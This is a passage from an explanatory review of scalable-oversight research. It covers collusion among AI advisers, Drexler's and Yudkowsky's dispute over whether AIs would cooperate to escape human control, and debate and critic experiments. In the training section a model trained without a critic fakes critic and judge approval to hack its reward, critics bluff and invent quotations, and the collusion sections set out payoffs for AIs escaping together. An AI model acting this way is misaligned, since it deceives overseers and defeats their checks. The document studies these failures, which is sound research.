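This works only if the advisers take one another into account. In another of Collina and colleagues' examples, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer advise a judge, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 2 points for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. If each lawyer plans as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, the defence lawyer passes off half of the guilty as innocent, and the judge averages 5/3 points, the same as for convicting everybody. If the prosecutor takes the defence lawyer into account, the prosecutor does better by revealing who is guilty, because this doubles the number of convictions.

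### Biases that all the advisers share

The result depends on the advisers being biased in different directions. Suppose instead that the doctor is choosing between a drug and no drug, that 60% of patients need the drug, and that both advisers gain 5 extra points from any prescription, perhaps because both learned from research that oversells drugs. If they recommend the drug for everybody, the doctor learns nothing, prescribes it to everybody and averages 5.4 points instead of 7. Each adviser averages 10.4 points but would average 10 if it told the truth, so neither tells the truth. Adding a hundred advisers with the same bias would change nothing. The theorems still hold, but ε is now 2.5, so they guarantee the doctor only 7 − 5 = 2 points, which is less than the doctor would get by treating every patient wrongly.

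Collina and colleagues argue that a large enough market might satisfy their condition anyway. If every developer aims at the user's values, and their errors are independent and average out to zero, the mean of many systems will come close to those values. With ten possible actions and ten possible states of the facts, their formula requires 415 advisers to be 95% sure of an ε of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. A smaller number might be enough in practice, because the formula allows for the worst case, but far fewer than 415 companies build leading models. Those companies also use similar data and methods, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

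The experiments test whether a mixture of systems can match a user better than any single one. For 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini rate each action in the role of an everyday person and took these ratings as the user's aims. They created 100 advisers by rewording the instructions to the same model. The best weighted average of the advisers had about 52% less squared error than the best single adviser. The reduction was about 71% for film ratings from the MovieLens dataset, where the target was the average rating by real viewers. On OpinionQA, a collection of answers to American opinion surveys, the best combination of nine language models' answers matched individual respondents more closely than any one model's did.

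This is only modest support for the condition. The researchers fitted the weights to the user's known ratings and measured average error, whereas the condition limits the largest error. In the ETHICS test, the same model stood in for the user and all 100 advisers, so the model's own bias could not show up as an error. On MovieLens, a plain average of the advisers did worse than the best single adviser, as one would expect if many were wrong in the same direction.

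Collina and colleagues also simulated the game in which the user picks one adviser, with up to six advisers whose aims were tables of numbers. The user never did worse than the theorem guarantees and usually did better. In most cases, adding a second adviser markedly improved the user's result. These simulations confirm that the mathematics works for small cases, but they involve no conversation and no language model trying to mislead the user.

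The theorems also assume that each adviser commits to a fixed way of conversing, which the user knows and responds to optimally. Collina and colleagues argue that this assumption fairly describes models whose weights stay the same after release, but acknowledge that it fits less well as AI agents retain more between sessions.

An equilibrium also doesn't rule out that several advisers could gain by changing their behaviour together. In the example with rival drugs, a pact to mislead the doctor would not help both advisers, because their scores add up to twice the doctor's. But real companies could both gain by agreeing to raise the price of both drugs, which the table leaves out. By coordinating, rivals can create a shared interest against the user that doesn't cancel out.

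### Drexler's conditions for preventing collusion

Eric Drexler argues that developers can arrange AI systems so that pacts of this kind fail. He first made the argument in a report, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), and restated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025). It concerns systems that answer questions better than any person could but might give deceptive answers. Many safety researchers regard such systems as unusable until someone makes them trustworthy, because a system used to check another might collude with it. Drexler replies that collusion depends on circumstances, most of which the developers control.

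| | Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|---|
| Number | few systems have to take part | many systems have to take part |
| Defectors | the plot survives if some refuse | a single refusal ruins it |
| Diversity | the systems have similar histories and objectives | their histories differ and their objectives conflict |
| Communication | any system can reach any other | information flows through a few restricted channels |
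| Repetition | the systems decide repeatedly and see one another's actions | each decides once and sees little |
| Shared knowledge | all of them know these circumstances | they lack this common knowledge |

Repetition matters because partners who meet again can reward loyalty and punish informers. A fixed model with no memory of earlier tasks can do neither. Drexler adds that developers have ordinary reasons to prefer the right-hand column, because competition among different systems produces better plans, varied critics catch more mistakes, and restricted channels prevent unwanted dependencies. In his design, people choose among the proposed plans with advice from competing systems, specialized agents carry out the steps, and other systems monitor the work and report to people.

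Practice only partly matches the table's right-hand column. As the example of OpenAI's code reviewer showed, developers often use one model for several roles because it is their best. Language models learn from much of the same text, and many AI agents now keep records from one task to the next. Drexler has accepted in discussion that copies of a model may support one another's deceptions, and that people should treat them as a single source for some purposes. The table is therefore more useful as advice to developers than as a prediction of what they will do.

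Drexler's proposal conflicts with Brin's, although both writers want AI systems to check one another. Brin wants lasting individuals with identities and something to gain over time. Such systems would meet repeatedly and learn whom to trust, which Drexler's table lists among the conditions that make collusion easier. Drexler prefers systems with narrow tasks and no memory, which couldn't hold one another to account over the years as Brin wants. A design could combine the two, for example by giving lasting identities to companies but not to their models, but then the companies would have to stay honest rivals.

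### The reply that capable systems would cooperate

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, rejects Drexler's conclusion. If twenty systems are all much more intelligent than people, and all would do better by cooperating, Yudkowsky thinks it arrogant to expect a human arrangement to make them betray one another. Even without exchanging messages, he argues, each could predict how the others were likely to reason, and choose to cooperate if it expected them to do the same. People could not take part in this cooperation, because they cannot model the systems well enough to know which promises to believe.

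*What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares such a scheme to a few children ruling a city of sociopaths. The children can pay informers from a treasure chest, but only until the sociopaths are able to take the chest. Brin's rewards have the same problem, since a capable system might seize memory and processing power for itself. The supplement adds that a monitor has to be intelligent enough to understand the other systems' tricks, yet limited enough not to be dangerous itself. The systems would be most tempted to collude if people used them to work out how to make AI trustworthy, because success would end the untrustworthy systems' chances of ever taking control.

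The rewards in debate training are zero-sum, so, as a supporter of debate might point out, neither system can gain reward by helping the other. But the systems may care about more than those rewards. Suppose systems X and Y are both misbehaving, and each can expose the other or stay silent. In the table below, the first number in each cell is X's payoff and the second is Y's. The right-hand half adds the possibility that, if both stay silent, they escape human control and share the gains.

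| | Training: Y exposes X | Training: Y stays silent | World: Y exposes X | World: Y stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X exposes Y | 0, 0 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |
| X stays silent | −1, 1 | 0, 0 | −1, 1 | 5, 5 |

In training, X does better by exposing Y whatever Y does, and the payoffs in every cell add up to zero. In the world, if Y stays silent, X gets 5 by staying silent too and only 1 by exposing Y. Mutual exposure is still an equilibrium, but both systems prefer mutual silence, which is now an equilibrium too. With these numbers, X should stay silent if it thinks Y is more than 20% likely to do the same.

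The overseer could raise the reward for exposing a partner that stays silent. At 5 points, staying silent would never score higher than exposing the partner. But the reward has to match whatever the systems could gain by escaping. If they could gain control of everything people own, people could hardly offer a reward as large.

AI systems whose long-term aims would make them compete for the world's resources can still share an interest in escaping human control, because they would all lose everything if people shut them down. They might prefer to escape first and then divide the gains or fight over them. Yudkowsky argues that only systems with almost exactly opposite aims would lack this common interest, and that today's training methods can't set a model's aims so precisely. Conflicting aims would be more useful to people if some of the systems at least partly shared human values, because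 those systems would lose something by joining the others. This condition is close to Collina and colleagues', and it fails in the same way if all the systems depart from human values in the same direction.

### Drexler's answer, and the difference between pairs and crowds

Drexler argues that his plan does not require systems of limited intelligence, as critics have suggested, because it depends on the systems' circumstances. A system can gain from joint silence only if it has aims beyond its present task, knows that it can collude, and expects the others to cooperate. Developers can try to remove each of these conditions. They can give a system a single question, with no memory and no information about who else is answering. They can also save its state and rerun it many times with small changes, so that it cannot tell a test from real use.

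Drexler also points out that the claim is only that some arrangements prevent collusion, so describing others that don't does not refute it. This fairly answers anyone who thinks collusion is inevitable. It is less helpful to a developer, because a developer has to know whether one particular arrangement works, and successful collusion would look just like honest agreement.

Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but doubts that they could do anything useful enough before stronger ones arrive. Drexler answers that systems with narrow tasks could design and test defences, which people could build before any hostile system was able to attack. The dispute therefore depends partly on how much useful work people can get from AI systems before those systems can reliably predict one another's choices.

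Drexler may be right about large, varied groups and Yudkowsky about pairs. A debate between two copies of one model has almost every feature that Drexler associates with collusion. There are only two systems, they have the same history, and they exchange free-form messages over several rounds in full view of each other. The main safeguard against collusion is that either copy can ruin a pact by defecting. Training can make such copies compete, as it did in Kenton and colleagues' runs, but those runs used mathematics exercises in which the copies had nothing to gain beyond the reward.

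The payoffs above show how much having more systems could help prevent collusion. Suppose that twenty systems must all stay silent for the plot to succeed, that each would then gain 5 points, and that any exposure costs the silent ones a point as before. A system should still stay silent only if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that all the others will. But if the nineteen others decide independently, each must now be about 92% likely to stay silent, compared with 20% when there was only one other system. Yudkowsky's argument implies that superhuman systems would pass even this higher threshold, because they could predict one another so well.

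Developers can also give AI systems less to collude about. Some programs for solving optimization problems use guesses to decide where to search first, and a bad guess slows the search but doesn't make the final answer wrong. AI systems that supply only such guesses have few ways to deceive anybody, however well they cooperate. Few tasks work this way, though, and for the rest, the safety of a large group depends on how independent its members are. If the twenty systems are copies that always decide alike, each needs to be only 20% likely to stay silent, the same as in a pair.

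## Experiments in which an AI critic or opponent assists a judge

Researchers can test whether today's AI critics and opponents make a judge more accurate, though nobody can yet test whether superhuman systems would collude. In the simplest experiments, researchers prompt one or two existing models to criticise or argue, without training them further. They then show the result to a judge and compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers.

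The first experiments used written critiques. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries, and McAleese and colleagues found the same for code in 2024. Debate adds a participant who has a reason to dispute the critique.

### Stories that the judge cannot read

Early debate experiments had to simulate a gap in ability between debaters and judge, and most did so by hiding evidence from the judge. The debaters read a short story of several thousand words, while the judge saw only a question about it, two possible answers, and the passages the debaters quoted. Software checked that the quotations were genuine.

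In the first experiments, people debated for one or two rounds, and this did not make judges noticeably more accurate. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had more success with skilled debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). Julian Michael said in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, that they hired half of New York University's debate team. Judges in the study did better after debates than after consultancies, but this benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, many errors in the consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

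In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues showed that debate between AI models can help a judge find the right answer. For each speech, the debating model wrote 16 drafts and another model chose the most persuasive. Human judges were right 60% of the time with no help, 78% after hearing from a single AI consultant and 88% after a debate. AI judges scored 48%, 54% and 76% in the same conditions. Judges became less accurate when consultants were more persuasive, but more accurate when debaters were, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. This is the best early evidence for the claim by Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

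But an AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so the debate mainly helped by getting evidence to a judge who lacked it. An honest debater could win by quoting the decisive passage. People who oversee a very capable system may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow the reasoning, in which case quoting the evidence will not help them decide.

### When nothing is hidden

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate and consultancy on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro served as debater and consultant, and four models served as judges. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate helped all but the weakest judge, though less than giving the judge the article. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate still beat consultancy, but it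 did not reliably beat leaving the judge alone. Debate helped GPT-3.5, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made both the weakest and the strongest judge less accurate. The strongest judge was also Gemini 1.5 Pro, so it had little to learn from the debaters.

Debate's advantage over consultancy depends partly on how researchers choose the consultant's side. In both Khan's and Kenton's main experiments, the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right 50% of the time. If the consultant could choose its side, the same judge would be right as often as the consultant, which for Gemini 1.5 Pro was 84% of the time on Kenton's text questions with nothing hidden from the judge. Michael said that Khan's AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which largely explains its 54% accuracy.

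Kenton and colleagues also analysed the cases in which the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen. Judges were about as likely to believe a consultant who was wrong as one who was right. In debate, where the AI faced an opponent, judges caught far more of the wrong answers but also rejected more of the right ones. On questions about an article the judges could not see, they were more accurate overall with consultancy. Debate could still be the better source of training rewards, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward.

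These choices make it hard to compare gains across studies. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue that existing debate experiments don't generalize to other methods of oversight, and propose a common benchmark.

### A critic that is free to agree

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) withholds no information from the judge and does not assign sides. The proposer writes a solution and defends it, the critic decides whether it agrees, and the weaker judge rules the solution right or wrong. In the consultancy used for comparison, the proposer also defends its own solution. The problems are 976 programming-contest tasks and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

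The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. A judge that accepted every solution from Claude Opus 4.6 would be right about 61% of the time but score only 0.38, because it would never recognize a wrong one. The table shows how many points (hundredths) debate added to the judge's score, and the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself.

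| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

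Debate significantly helped the first three judges but did not help the last two. The size of the gains depended partly on the prompt's wording. With a simpler prompt, the first judge's gain fell from 14.0 points to 7.3. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that judges endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected hardly changed. The critic gave them something specific to look at, such as an input on which the program failed.

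Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the judges in the successful pairings gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. In theory, debate helps mainly because the exchange of rebuttals narrows a dispute until the judge can settle it. On these tasks, however, an answer followed by one independent critique works as well as a longer debate and takes less computation. Training might still make the later rounds useful, but these experiments could not show this.

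*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses two conditions to explain why debate helped some pairings and not others. First, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Every model in the study was better at checking solutions than at producing them, but this was true of judges as well as critics, so it did not predict where debate would help. A judge that classifies 70% of solutions correctly gains ten percentage points by adopting the verdicts of a critic that classifies 80% correctly, but gains nothing if the critic is also at 70%. In both failed pairings, the critic was barely better than the judge or no better.

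The second condition is that the judge treats the criticism as a claim to check. In the failed pairings, judges checked less after a critic had spoken and tended to summarize what each side had said. With gpt-oss, the share of correct verdicts that involved any checking fell from 82% to 31%.

The study cannot show whether the judge's checking matters separately, because it has only five pairings and both conditions held or failed together in each. In a follow-up post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal give some reason to doubt that it does. For Qwen3.5-35B, the judge in the table that almost always checked, recall (roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. They conclude that much of the gain probably comes from the critic's greater skill, with the judge "likely just rubber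 stamping". Some of the drop may arise because critics make their mistakes on the hardest problems. But to the extent that the judge does rubber-stamp, it offers little protection against a critic that is mistaken or dishonest.

The post adds three pairings on mathematics, which bring the total to five successes in eight. With gpt-oss on mathematics, debate counts as a success because it scored 0.75 and consultancy scored 0.68. But the judge also scored 0.75 when it saw only the solution, so consultancy had lowered the judge's score and adding a critic only restored it. Compared with showing the judge only the solution, debate clearly helped in four of the eight pairings.

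A commenter on the post objected that macro-F1 might favour debate, because it rewards a judge that divides its verdicts more evenly. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy also rose in all five successful pairings, by 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points. The commenter also objected that a critic free to agree "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", whereas the case that matters for safety has two opposing sides. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates were not adversarial. Their results are therefore good evidence that an independent second opinion helps, but they do not show how a judge would cope with a critic that attacks every answer in order to win.

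### What the judge already believes

Michael and colleagues' judges began with no strong opinion, but people outside a laboratory usually have one. Carro and colleagues (2026) chose ten little-known developments in science and technology and recruited people so that about half began with a relevant false belief. For example, somebody who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Each person chose between two statements like this one, read a debate about them between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

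The study included 507 people in five conditions. In the main debate condition, the share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. People who read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject were right 58.4% of the time, which was not significantly better than guessing.

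The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is weaker than it looks. The debate group happened to start well below 50%, so it had more room to improve. Afterwards, the debate group was at 57.6% and the consultancy group at 48.8%. The percentages imply only 80 to 90 people in each group, so chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

The same debates did much less for AI judges. The table sets some of Carro's results beside Khan's.

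| Judge | Hidden from the judge | Right before any help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Khan) | the story | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI model (Khan) | the story | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People (Carro) | nothing | 41% | 49% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 (Carro) | nothing | 85% | not tested | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Carro) | nothing | 85% | 77% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B (Carro) | nothing | 72% | not tested | 48% |

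GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4's loss is significant after consultancy but not quite significant after debate. Three other commercial models changed little.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies facts the judge lacks. Khan's judges could not have known what happened in the story. Carro's AI judges had probably seen the relevant facts in training, so a debate gave them little new information but did give them a well-argued case for a falsehood. The human judges mostly did not know the facts, so they were more like Khan's. Prior knowledge may therefore explain part of the difference between human and AI judges in Carro's study.

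To test AI judges with false beliefs, the researchers wrote the beliefs into the models' instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 4% to 20%. These results are hard to interpret, because the researchers instructed the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false belief may just have been following the first instruction.

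A simpler explanation for Gemma's fall is that a judge can be too weak to follow the arguments. The results from Kenton's weakest judge also support this. Debate may work best when the judge is only somewhat less capable than the debaters. Carro and colleagues call this tentative because they did not vary the capability gap directly. If this is right, it is a problem for scalable oversight, which has to work when the gap is large.

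Speaking order also seems to sway human judges. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment on rhetorical tricks, judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Each of the four stories always had the same speaking order, so differences between the stories may explain some of the gap. Khan and colleagues dealt with a similar bias in AI judges by having them judge every debate twice, once in each order.

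Warning people about tricks might help. The 88 people who correctly identified which side had used one were less likely to choose that side (48% versus 63%), but they were a minority. Judges who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons. Nobody has yet tested whether telling judges to focus on physical evidence would make them more accurate.

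### Juries and votes

The theory of judge hacking suggests juries as a remedy, and Carro and colleagues tried several kinds. When they grouped their human judges and took a majority vote, the majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debates and 62.5% after. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence raised the second figure to 65.3%, the study's best result for human judges. But individual judges in the same two conditions were right 61.3% of the time after the debates, so majority voting added about one percentage point, confidence-weighted voting added about four, and the rest of the improvement came from the debates.

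Some groups also talked for three to ten minutes before giving a final answer. The discussion made almost no difference to accuracy, with 63.0% of their members right before it and 62.2% after.

For the AI juries, the researchers wrote a true or a false belief into each judge's instructions. Judges with the true belief had a majority of one in half the juries and were outnumbered by one in the other half. If the judges all kept to their beliefs, juries of any size would therefore be right half the time. Juries of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did little better, reaching the right answer by majority vote 53.8% of the time, and juries of seven were not significantly better than juries of three. This confirms that voting cannot remove an error that most of the jurors share, but the design made that outcome likely. The experiment did not measure how often AI judges share errors without such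 instructions, though other researchers have measured this directly.

When three judges, all copies of one model, had to agree on an answer, discussion lowered the share of panels with the right answer from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels that already had a correct majority abandoned the right answer. When they didn't have to agree, discussion made little difference overall, but judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as judges in the majority. Minority judges who were right changed their answers more often than those who were wrong.

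Panels of seven judges drawn from five different models did better. Discussion raised their share of correct individual answers from 58.3% to 64.3%, and this time the judges with the false belief changed their minds more often. The researchers also gave these judges different demographic profiles, so the benefit could come from the variety of models or of profiles.

### Does discussion beat a vote?

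Recent evidence suggests that copies of a single model do better by voting than by discussing. Choi and colleagues found this in 2025 with five copies of a small model, and in Carro's experiments voting clearly beat discussion that had to end in agreement.

Discussion looks best in the mixed panels, but Carro and colleagues did not compare it with a simple majority vote among the same judges, so it is unclear whether discussion among different models beats a vote. Seven independent judges who were each right 58.3% of the time would reach about 68% by majority vote, compared with 64.3% for discussion. However, the researchers had given these judges shared beliefs, so they were not independent, and a real vote would probably have scored below 68%.

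Cooperation has had its most striking result on questions where two models disagree, which a vote between them cannot settle. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, collected 620 expert-level questions on which two models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In the cooperative version, the models looked for the point on which they differed, examined it, and could change their answers. A much weaker judge then gave the final answer, and was right 49.2% of the time after debate and 62.1% after cooperation.

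The study also includes two comparisons that put this gain in perspective:

| What the judge, or the user, relied on | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Separate arguments from each model, with no exchange | 57.0% |
| Cooperative search for the point of disagreement | 62.1% |
| The stronger model's first answer, with no judge | 64.6% |

With a weak judge, debate was no better than tossing a coin between the two answers, and worse than letting the judge read each model's case separately. Cooperation did slightly worse on average than always trusting the stronger model, but the results differed greatly between the two pairs of models. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, cooperation reached 67.6%, compared with 64.9% for Kimi alone, so the discussion helped. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it reached 56.5%, compared with 64.4% for Claude alone. GPT-4o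 changed its answer readily in both directions, and Claude often gave up a correct answer.

The judges were also small, old models. When Jiang and colleagues used stronger judges with GPT-4o and Claude, debate instead did better by about three percentage points. This fits their explanation that a weak judge cannot decide between two sophisticated arguments, while a more capable one can learn from comparing them.

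Cooperation also leaves the judge with little to do. The two models agreed on about 98% of the questions, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, so it almost never objected when they agreed on a wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow their instructions and reason reliably. That may be reasonable when the aim is better answers from well-behaved models, but a judge that accepts whatever two models agree on offers no protection if they share an error or collude.

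## Experiments that train models by debate

In the experiments described so far, no model learned from the judge's verdicts. But Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, and training changes the arguments the judge reads, so a judge that is accurate before training may not stay accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* presents its judges' accuracy only as a prerequisite for a safety case based on debate training.

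Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 problems, and the judge accepts 63 of the 70 right solutions and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The judge is right 87% of the time. Suppose the model then learns a confident way of writing that gets almost any solution past this judge. The judge might now accept 69 of the right solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The model's reward, which is the share of its solutions accepted, has risen from 69% to 96% although it solves no more problems, and the judge is now right only 72% of the time. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that this weakness is inherent in any training in which a model learns from its own verdicts without an answer key. Supporters of debate training hope that an opponent trained alongside the model will keep exposing such tricks.

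*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found early evidence that training models to debate helps judges reach correct answers. The researchers trained a small Llama model to defend assigned answers to questions about a story the judge couldn't see, and used the confidence of a GPT-4 Turbo judge as the reward. The judge became 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved. Training a consultant, which argues without an opponent, brought no such gain. By the end, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start. The consultant seemed to quote less, and mostly repeated itself.

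Refutation accounted for little of the improvement. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates, and 75% of the time when the two debaters wrote their speeches without seeing each other's arguments. In every debate, one debater had to defend the wrong answer, so the experiment could not show whether debate teaches a model to give right answers.

### Training a proposer against a critic

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The trained model started slightly below that and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising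 a stronger one.

Each round of the game had four steps:

1. The proposer reasoned privately, then wrote a solution ending in a final answer.
2. The critic, which was the same model with different instructions, read the solution, reasoned privately and wrote a critique. Depending on the run, the limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, and going over it cost reward in proportion to the excess.
3. The judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right.
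4. The proposer received r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received 1 − r. The training algorithm then adjusted the shared weights, using about half of each batch for each role.

The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained one version with the judge and no critic, which is ordinary RLAIF. They rewarded another version for matching the known answers, which gave a rough upper limit on what any judge could achieve.

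Accuracy on the validation problems peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone (RLAIF), 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the known answers. Debate therefore closed 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points, or about 45% of the gap, between RLAIF and training on the known answers.

The 45% is a rough figure because it rests on three runs of RLAIF, four of debate and only one with the known answers. If that single run had peaked one point higher, the share would have been 37%, and if one point lower, 57%. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that debate's peak was higher than RLAIF's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

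The results after the peak matter more, because a developer who has no answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and so cannot stop training at the right moment. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after the peak while the reward kept rising, but with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. The researchers also tracked the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and counted a fall in it as reward hacking. In the invented example above, this correlation drops from 0.69 to 0.20. In the experiment, it declined steadily under RLAIF and held up much longer under debate.

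Some of this difference may come from slower learning. To keep the two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. Both changes would delay hacking even if the critic had no effect. It is less clear that they explain debate's higher peak.

The researchers also matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Both roles improved at first and then levelled off, the critic after roughly a quarter of the training and the proposer after about 40%. They saw no clear sign that debaters were forgetting how to answer old tricks, a problem Irving and colleagues had feared.

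### How the unopposed model fooled its judge

In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on top of a pile during the day, and a secretary always types the top one. At lunch, the secretary mentions that letter 8 is done. The task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The model trained without a critic answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 was always the first letter typed after lunch. The right answer is 704, since the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch or may receive it at any point in the afternoon.

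The model then invented comments from a critic who "can't find flaws" and a judge who found the logic clean, and told the reader that the answer was "Very easy to follow. Correct. Easy win." The real judge repeated the faulty reasoning in its own words and accepted the answer.

This kind of impersonation appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The model also took unjustified shortcuts, used authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge's weights had not changed.

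Kenton and colleagues suggest that such tricks spread so easily because a judge's weakness may be much the same on every problem, whereas the mathematics differs from one problem to the next. When they trained a model on known answers, it did much better on practised problems than on new ones, but when they trained on a judge's verdicts, the reward carried over to new problems much more fully. They think learning to convince the judge generalizes more easily than learning to solve problems, so even a few hackable problems in the training data could affect a model's behaviour widely.

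### What the critic learned

With a critic present, the proposer did not learn to impersonate anybody, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally claimed that a problem was flawed. Some critiques exposed real errors, as the theory predicts. In one debate, the proposer had to find the smallest value of an expression in three positive numbers, and its answer depended on a sum that no three such numbers could produce. The critic pointed this out in under 100 words, and the judge ruled against the solution.

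Other critiques were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether a number had to be real. These sometimes won a few of the eight votes but seldom a majority. The critic behaved this way even when told to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. Critics told to argue against the proposer ended up behaving the same way, so the reward had overridden the instructions.

The word limit was essential. Kenton and colleagues report that in early runs without it, the critic dominated and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. They point out that the critic has an advantage because it can fit its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any attack. They now expect judge hacking to be the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrain the players. But a word limit might also stop the critic from explaining a subtle error, which the judge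 could then miss.

A further experiment tested whether the critic could have learned to be more helpful. The researchers froze the proposer and trained the critic using the known answers. The critic learned reasonably well when they rewarded it for saying correctly whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too resistant to changing its verdict, or its votes may have been too noisy; the researchers do not know which. Either way, a critic that can tell whether a solution is right may still struggle to convince a weak judge.

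### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

To test debate with a larger gap in ability, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its evaluations to fewer than fifty words. The model trained without a critic hacked this judge faster. A critique helped, and letting the proposer reply helped more. With both, the proposer almost matched the accuracy it had reached with the stronger judge and no reply. The reply had made no difference in preliminary runs with the stronger judge. Similarly, later rounds hardly changed the verdicts in the experiments with fixed models.

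The debates became worse. The critic often bluffed, invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the proposer of misreading the problem. The proposer replied in capital letters and made accusations of its own. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics when it could read the reply, and the proposer's opening solutions improved. The researchers call this a tentative point in favour of extra rounds.

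Kenton and colleagues also told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first it did so, and sometimes revealed the instruction, in one case by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". During training it came to ignore the instruction, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. This also happened without a critic, so the recovery is not evidence for debate. The critic again made the judge harder to hack. An instruction in a prompt is easier to train away than an aim the model has learned, and Kenton and colleagues describe the test as relatively mild.

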